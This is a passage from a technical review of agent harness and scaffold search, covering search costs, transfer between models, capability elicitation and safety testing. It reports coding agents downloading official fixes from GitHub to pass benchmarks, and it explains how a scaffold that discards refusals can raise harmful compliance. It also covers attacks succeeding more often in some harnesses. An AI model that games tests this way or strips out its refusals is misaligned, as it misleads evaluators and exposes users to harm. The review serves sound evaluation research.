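In Miyai and colleagues' experiments, the full search with GPT-5.6 Luna took 890 attempts and cost $117, or about 13 cents per attempt. The true cost is probably higher, because the token counts seem to leave out the optimiser's calls. If the new harness also costs 13 cents per task and the alternative is five attempts per task, the search breaks even at N = 117 / (0.657 − 0.131), or about 223 tasks. On the benchmark's 89 tasks, five attempts each would cost half as much as the search.

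Task-CoEvolve makes the search cheaper by running only about a fifth of the tasks for each new harness. It favours tasks with mixed results so far, giving a task that earlier harnesses solved a share p of the time a weight of roughly p(1 − p), plus a bonus if it has few results. Favouring such tasks distorts scores, as it does with AFlow's filter, so Task-CoEvolve applies a correction. It starts from the past success rates and, for each task it runs, adds the new result minus the past rate, divided by the chance of picking that task. For example, if the new harness solves a task with p = 0.5 and a 40% chance of selection, the estimated total rises by (1 − 0.5) / 0.4 = 1.25 tasks.

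With Luna, this cut the search cost to $30 and the break-even point to about 57 tasks. The winning harness scored 61.8%, solving one task fewer than the full search's winner.

The calculation assumes that five attempts and the new harness raise scores equally, and that the harness keeps its gain on new tasks. If the gain on new tasks is zero, as in the held-out test on Terminal-Bench, the search never becomes worthwhile, however often the harness is used.

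The cost per use can also change. On three of the four tasks in HarnessOpt-Bench, the harnesses with larger gains also used more tokens. In one search on OfficeQA, Opus 5 wrote harnesses that ran four, then five, then six attempts at each question in parallel, which is a form of repeated sampling. A harness that costs six times as much per use as the original never becomes cheaper than running the original with five retries.

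HarnessFlow's harness, by contrast, cost $0.172 per task on SWE-bench Verified and solved 75.4% of tasks, while Codex cost $0.569 and solved 68.7%. The search ran 16 harnesses on 100 tasks five times each, for a total of 8,000 runs. At 17 cents per run, that is about $1,400, not counting the cost of the coding agent. The saving over Codex would repay that amount after roughly 3,500 tasks.

Lee, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Harness Self-Improvement*, argue that search is worthwhile only when its overhead is very small. Their method needs one new run and one comparison per round. On 30 invented machine-learning research tasks, Claude models with the improved harnesses won more comparisons than the same models at higher reasoning settings. With Opus 4.8, the improved harnesses also cost up to 60% less than the most expensive setting. Language models judged the outputs during the search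 and at the end, so part of the gain may come from fitting the harnesses to what such judges prefer.

### Moving a harness to another model

When a harness helps several models, they share the expense of one search. AFlow's workflows helped all four models in its transfer test, but whole harnesses seem to transfer less well. HarnessOpt-Bench ran all 180 submitted harnesses on two models that the optimisers had never used. The table gives the average share of missing points recovered.

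| Task | Model used in the search | First new model | Second new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OfficeQA | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 47% | GPT-5.4 mini, 4% | Grok Build 0.1, 24% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 30% | GPT-5.4 mini, 10% | Grok Build 0.1, 1% |
| Terminal-Bench | Grok Build 0.1, 13% | GPT-5.4 mini, 2% | GPT-OSS-120B, 3% |

The fourth task, GAIA, is weak evidence about transfer because its starting harness doesn't work, so any working harness counts as a gain. Its results do show how easily a harness can break. All GAIA harnesses written by GPT-5.6 Sol scored zero on Grok Build because the model's interface rejected their requests. The same failure occurred in 24 of 356 evaluations across all four tasks. A single unsupported setting can cause it, and a programmer could probably fix it in minutes.

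Two other studies found better transfer. Huang and colleagues moved the harness they had found with GPT-5.3-Codex to six other models without a new search. All six improved, by ten points on average, slightly more than the source model gained. Most of the gains equal one or two of the 18 test tasks, and some scores, such as GPT-4.1's 53.8%, don't fit 18 tasks run a few times, so some runs probably left tasks out. In *From Failed Trajectories to Reliable LLM Agents* (2026), a harness repaired using GPT-5 mini's failures on GAIA improved that model's results by 18.4% and those of four others by 5.5% to 9.5%.

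Whether a gain transfers to other models probably depends on whether the new harness corrects a fault in the old harness or in the model. With Luna, the Task-CoEvolve search found that the agent always slept for a fixed time after typing a command. These waits used a quarter to a third of the time budget, and about a fifth of attempts timed out. The new harness checks the terminal and continues as soon as the prompt returns, which should help any model. A harness in HarnessOpt-Bench also had a fault of its own, because it showed the model only the first 512 words of each document it found. The answer to one question, the title of a television episode, appeared much further down. The optimiser added the best-matching passage to each search result, and the model then answered correctly in all three attempts.

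Other repairs make up for a model's own habits. *One Recipe, Many Harnesses* (2026) evolved harnesses for three models fixing bugs in eight programming languages, and traced much of the gain to correcting execution faults. In many of the failures that became successes, the model had understood the bug but made a mistake in carrying out the fix. For all three models, such faults were rarest in Python, and the gains were about zero there, where the models already followed the rules that the search would have added. GPT-5-mini gained little in any language.

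The value of a harness also depends on how well the model can use it. *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* (2026) treats writing useful changes to a harness and benefiting from them as separate abilities. According to a summary in *Harness Self-Evolution*, an online guide to agents, the study found no reliable link between the two abilities, or between either one and how well a model solves tasks on its own. A model that is good at rewriting harnesses may therefore be a poor choice for testing whether they help.

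### Diagnosing a failed search

When a search finds no improvement, there may be little left to gain on that benchmark, the optimiser may be too weak, or the budget may be too small.

Trying other existing harnesses is one way to check for remaining headroom. In HarnessOpt-Bench, the OpenCode agent scored 60.7% on Terminal-Bench in its standard version but only 38.0% in a slower build, which timed out on 45 of 111 attempts, compared with 9 for the standard one. The 45 searches that started from the slower build gained about one point on average, although the same model scored more than 20 points higher with the standard version. Some of the delay may have come from parts that the optimisers couldn't change.

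Retries also help estimate how much room there was for improvement. In the comparison with parallel sampling, one attempt solved 67.6% of the tasks and five attempts solved 82.0%, so the model could solve about another 14% of the tasks, but not reliably. The evolved harness gained only two of those 14 points. Some of that unreliability may be impossible for any harness to fix, but the small gain is hard to explain by a lack of room for improvement alone.

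An experimenter can test how much the optimiser matters by using a stronger one on the same budget. On OfficeQA, harnesses written by Opus 5 recovered 60% to 67% of the missing points, while those written by GPT-5.6 Terra recovered 21% to 26%. Extra rounds may not make up for a weaker optimiser. *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* found that a cheaper optimiser could afford more rounds but produced worse harnesses. In the retry comparison, each model rewrote its own harness, so GPT-5.4 mini's poor results may reflect its weakness as an optimiser.

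A search budget may be too small to try enough candidates, or to run each one enough times to recognise a good one. The search probably tried too few candidates if the best score was still rising when it ended. On four of HarnessFlow's six benchmarks, the eventual winner appeared in round 10 or later. If each candidate had too few runs, rerunning the top few several times should change their order. *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* recommends several independent searches over a single long one with the same budget.

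For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a weak optimiser is the least likely explanation, because the same procedure improved the other two models. A small budget is quite possible, since the search tried ten candidates with one attempt per task. The headroom is unknown, but it could be measured by running Terminus 2 five more times on each of the 26 tasks it failed out of 89. That would take 130 runs, compared with 890 for another full search. If DeepSeek solves many of the 26 at least once, a better harness could still make those successes more reliable. If it solves almost none, a new harness would have to enable it to solve tasks it couldn't solve before, which Kim and colleagues found to be much rarer.

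## What a scaffold's score tells an evaluator about the model

A score J(M, H) belongs to a model M and a scaffold H together, but an evaluator often wants to know what M could do with a better scaffold. Call this C(M), the highest score that any permitted scaffold could get with the model. Since H is one of those scaffolds,

C(M) ≥ J(M, H)

A model's score with a given scaffold is a lower bound on what the model can do. If it solves 40% of a set of tasks with a crude scaffold, it should solve at least that many with a good one. The score doesn't set an upper bound, so a low score can't show that the model lacks an ability.

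The bound depends on which scaffolds are permitted. Ding and colleagues' household program solved every search task without calling the model, so if such programs counted, C(M) would be perfect on those tasks for every model. The scaffold has to give general help, such as tools, instructions and retries, without including the answers. A tool can also supply the answers. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) first ran coding agents with web access, and in 71% of the attempts by DeepSeek and Qwen models the agent downloaded the official fix from GitHub, so they discarded those runs and blocked the network.

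A scaffold found by search usually raises the lower bound on the model's capability, but its score describes the model and scaffold together, on the kind of task used in the search. For example, Kim and colleagues' optimised classification harness solved fewer tasks than the starting harness on three new datasets when both had 64 attempts.

Comparing two models is harder than finding a lower bound on one model's ability. Model A may beat model B with one scaffold and lose to it with another, so comparing them requires running both with several scaffolds.

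### Four Claude models in three scaffolds

In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran nine models on nine agent benchmarks, making 21,730 attempts at a cost of about $40,000. One of the benchmarks, CORE-Bench Hard, gives an agent the code from a published scientific paper. The agent has to install the software, run the code and answer questions about the results.

The table shows the percentage of 45 tasks that each of four Claude models solved. The Generalist Agent is a scaffold for many benchmarks, CORE-Agent is specific to CORE-Bench, and Claude Code is Anthropic's coding harness. The scores come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *CORE-Agent* page, *Claude Code* page and full *CORE-Bench Hard* ranking, and each is from a single run.

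| Model | Generalist Agent | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 33.3 | 42.2 | 77.8 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 33.3 | 37.8 | 62.2 |
| Sonnet 4 | not listed | 28.9 | 46.7 |
| Opus 4.1 | 35.6 | 51.1 | 42.2 |

Opus 4.5 solved 19 tasks with CORE-Agent and 35 with Claude Code, at about half the cost. Opus 4.1 solved four fewer tasks with Claude Code than with CORE-Agent and fell from first place to last. That drop could be chance, but even if Opus 4.1 had matched its CORE-Agent score, it would have ranked only third among the models run with Claude Code.

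In a December 2025 post, *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, the leaderboard team says it doesn't know what caused the result and offers two guesses. Anthropic may have tuned its 4.5 models to work well with Claude Code. Alternatively, CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, which helped weaker models, may hinder stronger ones. The team also corrected grading errors by hand, which raised the score for Opus 4.5 with Claude Code to 95%, or 42 of the 44 tasks they kept. The leaderboard lists no corrected scores for the other pairs, so only the uncorrected 78% is comparable with theirs.

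### How typical the reversal is

Other grids also contain large changes, though most pairs move much less. In *Harness-Bench*, Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran ten models in seven harnesses on 274 office and programming tasks. Kimi-K3 scored 9.5 points higher with OpenCode than with Claude Code, which moved it from ninth of ten models to joint third. GPT-5.6 Sol's scores in six of the seven harnesses were within 3.3 points of each other.

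Yao and colleagues ran each combination once, so some of the smaller differences are probably noise. Liu and Han checked for noise by rerunning unchanged systems. They tested seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness with a single command-line tool. On 45 hard bug-fixing tasks, switching harnesses changed the outcome of a median 13% of tasks, and so did rerunning the same harness. On a larger set of 445 tasks, eight of twelve differences between harnesses were at most 5 points, allowing for uncertainty.

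The exceptions were specific pairs of harness and model. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two harnesses, apparently because it doesn't continue a reply that reaches the output limit. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode scored 14 points above mini-SWE-agent on the hard tasks.

Whether the model or the harness matters more depends on which ones an experiment includes. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) compared eight models and four harnesses and found that the range between models was 5.2 times as wide as the range between harnesses. In *DeltaScience* (2026), changing the harness around one model, HY4, raised the score by 11.0 points, while replacing HY4 with either of two other models inside a fixed harness lowered it by 5.1 or 6.0 points. Those models were fairly close in strength, and including a weak one would have made the choice of model look more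 important.

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, measured how far such rankings can be trusted. For a benchmark with nᵢ tasks and nₛ scaffolds, they define the reliability of a ranking of models as

σ²(model) / [σ²(model) + σ²(model × task)/nᵢ + σ²(model × scaffold)/nₛ + σ²(rest)/(nᵢnₛ)]

σ²(model) measures how much models differ on average over tasks and scaffolds. The other terms are sources of error in the ranking, such as one model doing unusually well with one scaffold. Adding tasks shrinks only the terms that contain nᵢ. If σ²(model) and σ²(model × scaffold) are both 1 and the number of tasks is unlimited, the reliability is 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5 with one scaffold and 1 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.8 with four.

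On the nine benchmarks of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, rankings of model–scaffold pairs had reliabilities of 0.94 to 0.99, while rankings of the models alone had reliabilities of 0.15 to 0.84. On Online Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark, unlimited tasks would raise the reliability of the model ranking only from 0.148 to 0.153. The estimates are rough because most of these benchmarks have just two scaffolds.

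Model rankings were most consistent across scaffolds on CORE-Bench Hard, despite the reversal among the Claude models. This is probably because the full list ranges from models that solve 4% of the tasks to models that solve more than half. Any reasonable scaffold can separate models that far apart, but the order of models with similar scores near the top can depend on the scaffold.

### How hard an evaluator should try

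The lower bound matters most in tests of dangerous capabilities, such as hacking or help with biological weapons. Suppose a company has promised extra safeguards for any model that scores 50% on such a test. If scaffolds mattered as much there as on CORE-Bench, an evaluator using CORE-Agent would have measured Opus 4.5 at 42% and reported that it didn't need the safeguards. The evaluator would have been wrong even after trying two scaffolds, one of them built for the benchmark.

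Capability elicitation means getting the best performance out of a model. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) lists better prompts, tool access, agent scaffolds and choosing among several answers as elicitation techniques. It has standardised its elicitation experiments and published a checklist. In a 2026 post, AISI warns that standard evaluations limit how much computation an agent can use. Raising the limit changed the measured capability, the difficulty of the tasks agents could solve and the apparent speed of progress.

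*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) also argues that a developer's test measures what the model does with the developer's own prompts, scaffold and budget, and that an outsider with a better harness may get more out of the same model.

The possible error from judging a model by its score in one harness varies a lot. In *HarnessOpt-Bench*, GPT-5.4 mini's scores on 66 GAIA questions across five existing harnesses ranged from 17.2% with mini-SWE-agent to 50.8% with OpenHands. Yet mini-SWE-agent was the best of the five on OfficeQA with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so a harness that works well in one test may be a poor default for the next.

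*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three scaffolds on five models. On the second level of GAIA, Claude Opus 4.7's scores with its best and worst scaffolds differed by 14 points when crashed runs counted as failures, and by 28 points after Starace removed runs affected by a software bug. The larger figure may be too high if the bug mostly hit long, difficult runs. The simplest scaffold also had a different web tool. Among the three Claude models at this level, the strongest gained the most, although Starace had predicted that scaffolds would matter less for stronger models. The gap for GPT-5.5 was only 6 points.

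Starace also cites an earlier result from Pimpale and colleagues, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% on SWE-bench Verified with little elicitation and 62.2% with a lot.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found almost no difference in a similar check, *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026). A model's time horizon is how long a human expert needs for tasks that the model completes about half the time. METR's usual scaffolds are the ReAct loop and Triframe, in which several copies of the model propose actions and rate them. For this check, METR ran Opus 4.5 in both Claude Code and ReAct, and GPT-5 in both Codex and Triframe.

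METR resampled its results to compare Claude Code and Codex with its own scaffolds. Claude Code won in 50.7% of the samples and Codex in 14.5%, and neither difference was statistically significant. Raising Claude Code's token budget from 8 million to 32 million barely changed the result. METR also read the transcripts of tasks on which Claude Code or Codex did much worse than METR's scaffolds. Some of those failures were correct answers that the scoring code had rejected for extra spaces or line breaks, so METR rescored them.

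Opus 4.5 scored 36 points higher with Claude Code than with CORE-Agent on CORE-Bench, and gained nothing from Claude Code over ReAct on METR's tasks. The tasks differ, but I suspect the comparison scaffolds explain more of the gap. ReAct leaves nearly every decision to the model, while CORE-Agent comes with detailed instructions. METR's result suggests a simple, well-tested loop can be a good default, but it doesn't show that every default is good. Comparing scaffolds as METR did takes little effort relative to the harm that could come from missing a dangerous ability.

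Attackers can also retry, and one success is enough if they can tell when an attempt has worked. A model that succeeds on 2% of attempts has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 independent attempts. An evaluator should therefore report pass@k, with k set to the number of attempts a plausible attacker could make.

It is hard to say when an evaluator has tried hard enough to elicit a model's capabilities. One reasonable standard is to match the effort of likely attackers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company's safety policy a score of 50% on this point, because the policy listed elicitation techniques but never compared them with what attackers might do. Outside evaluators also depend on the developer for some information. METR based its risk assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max partly on OpenAI's statements about elicitation and the tools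 available to the model.

### Why a safety test doesn't carry over to a new scaffold

A model that passed its safety tests may not be safe inside a new scaffold, even if its weights are unchanged. A scaffold can change the tools the model uses, the text it reads and which of its outputs take effect, and any of these can change how the whole system behaves.

The way a scaffold chooses among a model's outputs can, by itself, greatly change how often the system complies with harmful requests. Suppose a model complies with a harmful request 10% of the time and refuses otherwise. A scaffold that takes five independent samples and follows the majority would comply about 0.9% of the time. If the scaffold instead discarded refusals, perhaps because a search found that they lower the score, it would comply 41% of the time.

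Reliability can change in the same way. Kapoor and colleagues found agents that booked flights with the wrong credit card, and they note that web benchmarks score an agent zero whether it declines to answer or leaks a user's card details. Two scaffolds with equal accuracy could therefore pose very different risks. On one web benchmark, the task instructions were to return a blank answer if the agent found nothing, but the scaffold's instructions were to return an answer marked as unsuccessful. Some models then returned an explanation, which the grader marked wrong.

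Several studies from 2026 measured the safety of the same models in different harnesses. *HarnessRisk* (2026) found that attacks on the same model could succeed more than four times as often in one harness as in another. The ranking of models also changed, with GLM-5.2 the safest in Nanobot and MiniMax M3 the safest in OpenClaw and Hermes. Agents often completed the user's task even when the attack succeeded, so a test of task completion alone would have missed these attacks.

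*OpenSkillRisk* (2026), which tests agents on risky add-on instructions from third parties, suggests that the model mostly determines whether an agent recognises a risk, and the harness determines whether the agent can stop the task. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) found that safety results for a base model did not reliably hold for the scientific agent built around it. The agents did not uniformly get worse at answering science questions, so checking ordinary performance would not have revealed the change in safety.

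But a change in measured safety can come from the answer format rather than the model's behaviour. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) compared six models answering directly and through three scaffolds. According to Starace's summary of its 62,808 tests, the scaffolds had little effect on measured safety once the answer format was the same. This probably differs from the *HarnessRisk* result because many attacks on agents depend on tools and files, which a question-and-answer test doesn't involve.

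A scaffold can also make a model safer. *Safety Under Scaffolding* cites an evolutionary search by Rosser and Foerster that improved safety by 79.4%. But any search keeps changes that raise its score, even if they don't improve the behaviour the evaluator cares about.

An evaluator should rerun the safety and reliability tests whenever the scaffold changes, with the same tools and permissions the system will have in deployment.

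### What to report about a searched scaffold

Each item in this list guards against a mistake that could make a scaffold or a model look better or worse than it is.

1. Equal budgets. Every system should get the same amount of money or tokens per question, including retries and calls that choose between answers. Otherwise extra samples can look like better structure, which is a problem in the HierFlow and FlowMAS comparisons.

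2. Self-consistency and a larger model as baselines. Without them, a search can get credit for a gain that voting or a better model would also have produced. *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* supplies the evidence on voting, and Kim and colleagues the evidence on larger models. For bug fixes, several parallel attempts and a judge can replace the vote.

3. Separate test data. A search that scores its winner on the tasks used to choose it will report too high a score, a risk in Lee and colleagues' terminal results. *HarnessOpt-Bench* has a good procedure for avoiding this. The optimiser sees full traces for the development tasks, only an average score for the validation tasks and nothing from the test tasks.

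4. Repeated runs of both the search and the finished scaffold. One lucky run can otherwise pass for an improvement, as Zeng and colleagues showed. Liu and Han estimate that with 45 tasks, an experiment detects a difference of a dozen points only about half the time. With 445 tasks, it detects a difference of 5 points about four times in five. Researchers who can afford only one search should state this and still rerun the old and new scaffolds several times.

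5. Results by difficulty and by number of attempts. An average can hide a lack of progress on hard tasks, and a lead at one attempt can vanish at 64, as both did in Kim and colleagues' experiments.

6. Search cost, including the optimiser's own calls, listed separately from the cost per question. A scaffold that looks cheap may never repay its search, and Miyai and colleagues' figures appear to omit the optimiser. Token counts should accompany the dollar amounts because prices change. Kapoor and colleagues note that the price of OpenAI's o3 fell by 80% after its release.

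7. A swap of models and scaffolds. The smallest useful version runs two models with the old and new scaffolds, which makes four combinations. This guards against treating the fit between one model and one scaffold as a general property of either. On CORE-Bench, a test with only Opus 4.5 would have put the gain from switching to Claude Code at 36 points, and a test with only Opus 4.1 would have found a loss of 9. The transfer results in *HarnessOpt-Bench* are another reason to run this test.

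8. The scaffold's code, prompts and logs. A score can't reveal rules written for one benchmark, like those that Ding and colleagues found by reading code. Kapoor and colleagues used automated log analysis to discover that an official scaffold for TAU-bench, a customer-service benchmark, contained examples from the benchmark itself. They had already paid for the runs and had to exclude them. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) asks for disclosure in every comparison of agents. For a dangerous-capability test, publishing a strong scaffold could help attackers, so sharing it privately with other evaluators may be the better choice.
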